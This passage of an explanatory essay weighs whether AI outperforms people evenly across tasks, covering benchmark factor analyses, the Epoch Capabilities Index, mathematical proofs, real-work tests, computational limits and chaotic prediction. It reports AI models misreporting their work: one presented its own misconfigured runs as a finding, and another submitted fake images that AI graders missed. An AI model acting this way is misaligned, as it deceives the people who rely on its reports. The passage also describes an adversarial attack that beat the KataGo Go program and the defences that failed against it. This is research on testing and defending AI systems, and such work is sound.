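Shared training may also raise the correlations. Krakauer points out that models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, which may be why their scores correlate. Developers also train their models to do well on known benchmarks. A company with more money can do this for every benchmark at once, and its models would then lead on all of them even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. Such a lead might not extend to tasks that nobody trains for.

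People also choose which tasks become benchmarks, and they favour tasks that are easy to present as text and to grade. Zhu's main analysis left out the leaderboard's only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and that researchers should add tests of more basic cognitive skills. AI graders may also add a bias of their own. In *AGC-Bench*, the general factor explained 85.5% of the variance on tests that a language model graded, but 73.6% on those graded by a formula. This is only a hint, because the two sets of tests differed in other ways.

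Krakauer thinks AI models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variance in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. Developers began training models to reason at length before answering at that point. However, the later group contained only four models, and Zhu's larger sample from 2026 still had one dominant factor.

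Krakauer's other evidence for trade-offs is that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative after he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. Removing the factor produces almost the same average by itself. If five benchmarks depend equally on the factor, as these nearly did, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to zero. A high remainder on one benchmark then has to come with low ones elsewhere, so the average correlation is about −1/4 whether or not the abilities compete.

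### One scale for models, many human levels

Even a perfect general factor among AI models would not show that they outperform humans evenly, because the factor describes only how models differ from one another. Similarly, a general factor among dogs would not show how dogs compare with chimpanzees.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps to show why. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into this single scale. Its method, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

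S = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model gets half the points when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As with Elo ratings, only differences matter and the zero is arbitrary.

Suppose a model with a capability of 174 takes two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1. It scores 92% on the one with a difficulty of 150 and 17% on the one with a difficulty of 190. If people score 50% on both, the model is far ahead of them on the first and far behind on the second, even though the same capability number determines both of its scores. Increasing its capability raises both scores, and at a capability of 190 it would match people on the harder benchmark.

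The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October 2026 with 169. The 11 November issue reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied soon afterwards. At 14 points a year, the remaining 16 points in the example would take about 14 months. ECI scores measure how far a model is ahead of other models, so they can't be used to tell which tasks it does better than people.

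The index gives each model a single capability score, so it can't show whether a model is better at some things than at others. Epoch calculates separate indices for particular domains to measure this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. So the AI system that is best on average isn't better than all its rivals at everything.

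### Famous theorems and ordinary charts

AI is furthest ahead of people in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the research-level problems that make up the hardest tier of the benchmark FrontierMath. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and human mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by 2025. Another concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof about the theory, whose written version is 1,147 pages long.

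AI can also do known mathematics very quickly. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in the 1990s, after years of work. A machine-checkable proof must spell out every step that mathematicians normally leave to the reader.

The same generation of models still can't reliably do the work of a small research organisation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on eleven of Epoch's tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the planning of studies. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get and one attempt without human help. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied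 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

However, Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, despite having many examples to follow. Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models Epoch tested did better at well-defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment.

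*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, although they have the highest ECI scores. The test shows that a system can be ahead of the world's best mathematicians and still be behind a competent graphic designer. It doesn't show that ordinary people outperform AI at these tasks, because the standard is that of a professional and most people would fail it too.

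A larger test, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelance professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate so far, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 met it on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra came out later, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

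The models also had unequal budgets. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project because it costs more to run, while the others had $50. A second AI agent inspected all three models' work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The results therefore measure each model together with the system around it.

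### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems. A model that could do an hour's programming might therefore fail at a minute or two of clicking through menus.

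AI has since become much better at operating computers. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. This is still only partial success, but AI is no longer helpless at clicking through menus.

The time horizon is less useful outside programming. 新智元 reports that across the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took the professional did not predict how hard it was for AI. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. A long data analysis may consist of steps that a model does well, while a short animation may require the model to notice that a movement looks wrong.

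Games are also useful for comparison because they have clear rules and a definite winner. In Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, and one bad choice can ruin a run much later. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. In the game's sequel, Astra won 35% at the hardest level, compared with about 95% for top players. An average player would do much worse, so AI may be better than most people at the game but still well behind the best.

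Tasks that need a body are a more obvious place to look for things that ordinary people do better. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people find difficult, such as chess, are easier for computers than things people do without thinking, such as walking. They also mention a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, which is to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The benchmarks in Zhu's study required nothing of this kind, so the general factor found in them is not evidence of how well a machine would do physical tasks like these.

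### Why mathematics got so far ahead

A likely reason for AI's uneven progress is that some answers are much easier to check than others. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reinforce those that succeed. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a chart communicates well or an experiment is worth doing.

The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence for this explanation. It tried replacing human evaluators with AI, but the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model and inspect its shape to discover this. A developer who trained a system to satisfy an evaluator that missed such fakes would partly be teaching it to deceive.

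Bourgon and Chalmers hoped that a capable mind could repair its own weaknesses, but AI has more difficulty using its strength in mathematics and programming to improve at work it cannot yet judge. This difficulty may be temporary, since AI's ability to judge can also improve, but it is a reason to expect some abilities to lag.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

A system can also have a serious weakness in a domain where it is far ahead. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In work from 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. During training, the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo did not change, so the adversary had a fixed target.

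The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost so many stones that it lost the game.

Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the player it beats. A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met, and predictions based on it can be badly wrong for a new opponent with an unusual style.

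People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program built on KataGo, without a computer's help while playing. Finding the weakness had taken a great deal of computing, so Pelrine did not simply outthink the program, but once the weakness was known, a person could exploit it with ordinary skill.

Repairing it proved difficult. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each one.

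| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions containing such rings | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Replacing the type of neural network | 78% |

The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically to defeat it. Most of the successful new attacks again involved rings. These results apply to the programs of 2024, and a program trained since may have overcome the problem.

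The experiments show that a program with an enormous lead in average play can still have a simple weakness. It is less clear how far this applies to AI in general. Go should be easier to defend than most tasks, because the rules are fixed and KataGo has practised against a strong opponent, itself, in millions of games. If it still had such a weakness, systems that deal with a messier world may well have more. On the other hand, KataGo did not learn from one game to the next. A human expert who lost to the ring once or twice would study the games and stop falling for it, and a machine that could do the same would be much harder to exploit repeatedly.

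### Whether the weak spots are closing

AI systems have been improving quickly on fixed tests where they were weak. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI, and the leading models scored zero when the foundation previewed it in July 2025. In September 2026, little more than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to a launch-day report in Latent Space, an AI newsletter. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, notes that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, which the older models in OpenAI's comparison lacked. The foundation also warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

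AI has also improved at other tasks where it was weak. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win Slay the Spire to winning more than nine runs in ten at the basic difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. This was about a sevenfold increase in the odds of success, and another of the same size would bring the rate to 58%. However, two results are a weak basis for a forecast, and some of the gain came from larger budgets and a reviewing agent.

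The choice of tests makes AI's remaining weaknesses harder to judge. Researchers design new benchmarks to be difficult for current models and retire old ones when models do too well on them. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks in which nearly half no longer distinguished well between the best models. There will therefore always be some benchmark with poor scores, even if AI's weaknesses are shrinking. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Their 65% average leaves out this success. But other choices make AI look better, since tasks that are hard to grade rarely become benchmarks.

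In computer work, AI's remaining weaknesses have shifted towards longer projects and less clearly defined tasks. In February 2026, Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job at Epoch, and AI failed every task. By October it could make an acceptable basic chart, but still had trouble deciding what a more complicated chart should leave out. If the general factor continues to drive progress, as it does in the ECI's formula, rising capability should eventually close these gaps too, though at different times. The general factor is a less reliable guide to weaknesses like KataGo's, because ordinary tests measure how a system does on typical problems. KataGo's ratings did not reflect its vulnerability to the ring because its usual opponents never tried it.

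## Tasks with a limit on how well anyone can do

Rising capability may close AI's remaining gaps, but it can't put a machine far ahead of people at a task they already do almost perfectly. The possible lead depends on the task's headroom, which is how much better than the best human performance anyone could do. Grace guesses that the domains that matter have a lot of headroom, but considers the question open. She sorts tasks by why they have a little or a lot of it.

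| Kind of task | Example | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| People already perform almost perfectly | Noughts and crosses | Little |
| People already get most of the value | Designing forks | Little |
| Doing better soon takes impossible amounts of computation or data | Forecasting the weather far ahead | Little |
| A contest against an opponent | Arguing a court case | A lot, relative to the opponent |
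| Thinking time limits how fast the work goes | Some areas of science | A lot |
| Theory suggests that the best possible performance is far beyond ours | Chess, perhaps | A lot |
| People use inefficient methods | Mental arithmetic | A lot |

Grace supposes that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. A machine might then design forks a thousand times faster than we do, but its forks could be at most about 5% better than ours. Before calculators existed, people could have predicted that a machine would beat us at arithmetic, because we can hold only a few digits in our heads and nothing about arithmetic requires that limitation. Grace suspects that we often make do with mental abilities meant for something else, as when she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics.

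### Perfect play and solved cubes

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so no one, however intelligent, can beat a careful child who knows the right replies. Skill still helps against an opponent who makes mistakes. A player who opens in the centre can force a win if the opponent replies in the middle of a side, but not if the reply is in a corner. A player who opens in a corner can force a win unless the opponent replies in the centre. Against someone who replies at random, opening in the centre leads to a forced win half the time and opening in a corner seven times in eight. But any adult can learn everything there is to know about the game in an afternoon.

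A Rubik's cube is either solved or not, and practised people solve it almost every time, so they have almost no room to become more reliable. They have some room to use fewer turns, since fast human solvers typically take 50 or more and no position needs more than 20. They have a great deal of room to get faster, as robots already solve the cube much more quickly.

Even when the success rate is high, the remaining room for improvement can also be important. If people succeed at a task 99% of the time, a perfect mind can raise the rate by only one percentage point, but it eliminates every failure. That matters far more in landing aircraft than in performing a party trick.

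### What more computing power buys

Suppose you have a pile of parcels and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly 100 kilograms. Each parcel is either in or out, so n parcels have 2ⁿ combinations, and each extra parcel doubles the number to check. A computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about ten more parcels in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table compares this with problems whose difficulty grows more slowly.

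| Steps needed for a problem of size n | With 1,000 times the computing power | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as large | 1,000,000 times as large |
| n² | 32 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | 10 elements more | 20 elements more |

A machine whose only advantage was speed would gain very little on problems in the last row, but a better method can help much more. For example, you can split 100 parcels into two groups of 50, list the possible totals for each group, and look for a total in one list that makes 100 kilograms with a total in the other. Each list has 2⁵⁰ entries, so this takes roughly as much work as checking every combination of 50 parcels, although it needs a vast amount of memory. This method doubles the number of parcels you can handle, while a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only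 ten. How much intelligence helps with a hard problem therefore depends mostly on whether a better method exists.

The computer scientist Ed Felten found diminishing returns in chess, in a post for CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while both computers and algorithms improved exponentially, so ratings grew only with the logarithm of the computation behind them. Felten suggested that designing intelligent machines may be similar. If the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, then over a time T it grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, and Good's intelligence explosion would not happen. Felten found this very plausible but wrote that "we can't know for sure".

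However, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or 500 points, and the improved program should score about 95% against its old self. A millionfold increase would bring that to 99.7%. Progress that looks slow in ratings can therefore be enormous when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten's argument about machine design works only if the output of design work behaves like a rating rather than like the odds, and we can't learn from chess whether it does.

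### A limit that binds every mind

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no method, known or unknown, solves a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. This minimum is called a lower bound, and it applies to a superintelligence as much as to us. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing.

An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every scale. A four-by-four product takes 49 multiplications instead of 64, and an n-by-n product takes about n^2.81.

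Later methods brought the exponent down to about 2.37 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It can't be below 2, because any method has to write down all n² entries of the product. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. One of them, Chris Umans, told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident of this, though he knew of no strong argument either way (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

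The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI proved in October that it is no higher, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reached the same figure with an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) then showed that this approach could not go any lower, which left open whether a different one could. The November proof rules that out by contradiction. Maier explains that an algorithm that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would end up smaller than the minimum size set by another theorem, so no such algorithm exists. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

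| Method | Exponent | Steps for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 100 million |

No intelligence will ever find a general method with an exponent of 2.2. But this only limits how the number of arithmetic operations grows, so a machine with faster chips, or more of them working in parallel, will still finish sooner. The limit is also weak for small matrices. For two-by-two matrices, it shows only that at least three multiplications are necessary. The second-to-last row of the table is also further from practical use than it looks, because it ignores constant factors that can be huge. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's original argument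 for 9/4 gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning it would not beat existing methods at any size.

OpenAI published another exact limit on the same day as the 9/4 proof. It concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard algorithm for computing it, one of the most heavily used in the world, has taken about N log N steps for N data points. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved the minimum to be roughly N times the square root of log N, under a standard way of counting steps. For a million points, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps than the standard algorithm takes, if constant factors are equal.

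张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another limit about four hours apart. Both proved that some polynomials can't be calculated efficiently using only arithmetic. The best-known example is the permanent, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus sign. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers calculate the determinants of large grids easily, but the number of arithmetic steps needed to calculate a permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

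Proved limits used to be rare. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the theorem about lists used in the 9/4 proof was the first of its kind. For such problems, mathematicians had previously proved only that a circuit must grow in proportion to its input, which means little more than that it has to read the input.

### Limits that people only presumed

Because lower bounds are hard to prove, most claims that a problem is intractable rest on people having tried for a long time to solve it faster and failed. The most famous such claim is that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't find one quickly, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This was still unproved in late November 2026. Aaronson felt that a proof was "not far",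 while Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher quoted by 张, thought it would need new methods.

Two other presumed limits had already been broken by then. In the 3SUM problem, you have n numbers and want to know whether any three add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. Checking every trio takes about n³ steps. A better method sorts the list and sweeps through it once for each number, which takes about n² steps. The other problem is finding the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. After decades without a substantial improvement on either problem, researchers hypothesized that nobody could lower these exponents, and used those hypotheses to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

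*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Researchers had earlier translated both problems into one about finding triangles in networks, to show that the triangle problem must be hard. Claude found a faster way to solve a version of the triangle problem, and the old translations immediately turned it into faster ways to solve the other two. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed.

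The speedup is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes about 1% of the steps, if constant factors are equal. To remove half of them, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The discovery shows that the presumed limit was wrong, but whether any method can beat it by a useful amount is still unknown.

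The new algorithm also shows how a proved limit can mislead people who overlook which methods it covers. Mathematicians had proved years earlier that certain restricted kinds of method need about n³ steps to find all the shortest routes. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to the new algorithm, which removes the distances from the problem and then counts triangles.

Many experts overestimated how much matrix multiplication could be improved, and many wrongly expected no improvement to be possible for 3SUM and shortest routes. Anyone who says that a superintelligence could not solve some problem efficiently should therefore have a proof, as should anyone who says that it surely could. Some presumptions that a problem is hard have survived so far. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that their algorithm does not help with the general problem of choosing true or false for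 each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, for which no known method is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices. Other presumptions are in doubt, including some that encryption relies on. Aaronson expects some of the algorithms that AI discovers to break encryption now in use.

### Ways round a hard problem

Some writers have concluded from computational limits that advanced AI would change little. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen lays out their argument and says he thinks every step is doubtful or false. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that the slightly larger rewards for doing so never add up to much.

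The technologist Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Copying doesn't make the AI more intelligent, so this reply alone doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would happen. But Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, and an AI that found more could keep improving. Even if it eventually stopped improving, it might by then be far more intelligent than we are.

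Gwern objects more generally that most proofs of difficulty concern exact answers to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and computer scientists presume that no method is fast for every list. Yet programs have found the shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

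Computational limits don't keep machines from planning good routes, but the task leaves little room for improvement. Existing software has found a world tour that even a perfect intelligence could shorten by less than a twentieth of a percent. An unaided person would do much worse, so the gap between people and machines is large here, while the gap between existing software and any future machine is negligible. When good approximate answers are easy to find, great intelligence gives little advantage, even on problems that are hard to solve exactly.

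An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines or barcodes placed on the floor. Spies who can't break a cipher can steal the key, bug the computer before delivery or read the message before the sender encrypts it. Gwern argues that the mathematics is often among the least important parts of a system's security. In mathematics itself, Claude's algorithm for 3SUM relies on a form of matrix multiplication but computes only the entries it needs, so it takes less time than writing down the whole product.

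The limits still matter for some tasks. Cipher designers deliberately look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just the worst, and where a nearly correct key is worthless. Neither approximation nor luck helps an attacker, who has to find a better method or bypass the cipher. Such tasks are probably a small share of what people want done. Sotala points out that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that humans are anywhere near it, and the same is true of limits in general.

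### Small edges in contests

Go is computationally hard by the usual measures, but programs still beat the best humans at it. A program only has to play better than its opponent to win, not perfectly. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the same point about P ≠ NP, which would limit human brains as well as computers. Robots trying to defeat humanity would need better rules of thumb than ours, not fast solutions to every hard problem.

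A small edge in each game becomes a large one over a long match. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins a best-of-five match 59% of the time, a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time. Gwern applies this to Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the best chess engine of 2016, which was rated 476 points higher and had an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that score as a win rate, and the engine doesn't give Carlsen extra pieces at the start, it has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

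The same arithmetic can make the last few percent of possible improvement valuable in business. Suppose a shipping company has $100 million in revenue and $97 million in costs. Planning software that cuts its costs by 1% saves $970,000 and raises its profit by almost a third. But if its rivals buy the same software, competition will probably force them all to pass most of the saving on to customers.

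Grace is unsure whether contests have much room for improvement, because a machine can beat humans by a wide margin without making the prize any larger. She imagines brilliant machine prosecutors facing equally good machine defenders, with trials ending much as they do now, and cleverer advertisements meeting better defences against them. That balance depends on both sides having comparable machines, so a defendant with a human lawyer would face the full gap in ability.

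## Prediction and long-term planning in an unpredictable world

People are bad at forecasting the weather far ahead, but there is little room for improvement because the atmosphere is chaotic. Tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so predictions fail after a limited time. If the events that decide a war or a company's fate behave the same way, even a mind far more capable than ours might not be able to predict them much further ahead than we can.

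### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts calculates such a limit for a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 centimetres between them. The ball bounces among them without friction, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. If R is the disk's radius, the angles differ by at least d/R. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

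2L × d/R = 2 × 5 × d/2 = 5d

Each collision therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, so N collisions multiply it by at least 5^N. Suppose the player places the ball with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 collisions the error has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. Quantum mechanics prevents the player from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

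The table shows how many collisions it takes for different starting errors to reach 2 centimetres.

| Error in the starting position | Collisions until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict only about four more collisions, because the error grows about fivefold with each collision and 5^4.3 is about 1,000. A player who can place the ball to within a micrometre can already predict about half the maximum possible number of collisions, so no intelligence could predict more than about twice as many.

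*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports the same pattern in simulations. In one, each new number was the previous number squared, minus 1.9. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extended the useful forecast from 49 steps to 74. In another, three bodies attracted one another by gravity. Improving the precision from the width of an atom to 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the smallest distance that has any meaning in physics, made the forecast last only 5.6 times as long.

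### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Simulations of the atmosphere have become steadily better at forecasting the next few days. But according to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), their forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on the local climate. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the measurements are.

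AI has improved weather forecasts within this limit. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, forecasts 15 days ahead. It beat the leading conventional system on 97% of the combinations of variable and lead time its developers tested, and took minutes instead of hours. WeatherNext 2, which Google released in November 2025, also covers 15 days.

The limit on weather forecasting is less certain than the pinball calculation. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would have given an AI weather model its best forecasts for 2020. With those conditions, its forecasts could stay useful for more than 30 days. These were not real forecasts, because the researchers used the weather that followed to choose the starting conditions. The result may also come from a flaw in such models. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one of them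 failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Averages may be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might predict such statistics better than we do and find patterns we have missed. It still could not predict the chaotic details, and in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

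### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players score far more than beginners, though neither group can predict where a ball will go among the disks. AI Impacts explains that the professionals catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that is worth many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They succeed by keeping the ball away from the places where its motion is chaotic.

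Correcting errors often also helps. Suppose a player could nudge the ball between bounces and see its position to within 0.1 millimetres. If the player corrects it after every bounce, the error never grows beyond about half a millimetre. If the player can react only after every fourth bounce, the error reaches 6 centimetres and the player loses the ball. Reacting after every bounce therefore lets the player manage with measurements 125 times cruder than reacting after every fourth. A fast machine could likewise use its speed to control things that it can't predict far ahead.

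An agent can sometimes remove the chaos altogether. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but vibrating its support fast enough can hold it upright.

Humans can plan despite chaos because much of the world is regular, and we use roads, contracts and timetables to make it more regular. Chaos would keep a superintelligence close to our level of planning only if we had already found nearly all the regularities that can be found, and nobody has shown that we have.

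However, steering requires a means of control. Nobody can adjust the atmosphere between storms, and a general can't take back an order after the battle. Opponents also adjust their plans, and a weaker side may prefer a chaotic situation because luck then counts for more. Chaos doesn't guarantee safety for humans, but it makes any plan with many irreversible steps fragile, whoever designed it.

Small advantages in prediction matter, as they do in games. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that future machines will plan only modestly better than we do, but it gives the example of a trading program that dominates its competitors by predicting the stock market five seconds further ahead.

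### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to companies and countries. They argue that these involve so many hard-to-predict people that forecasts fail beyond some horizon, though they do not claim that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Forecasting further ahead takes more skill and data up to that horizon, beyond which a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb.

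Suppose that each day's temperature keeps 80% of the previous day's departure from normal, and the rest is random. An expert knows today's temperature and how the system works, while a novice always predicts the normal temperature. The expert can account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in tomorrow's temperature. Five days ahead, this falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Ten days ahead, it is 1%, so the expert has almost no advantage over the novice.

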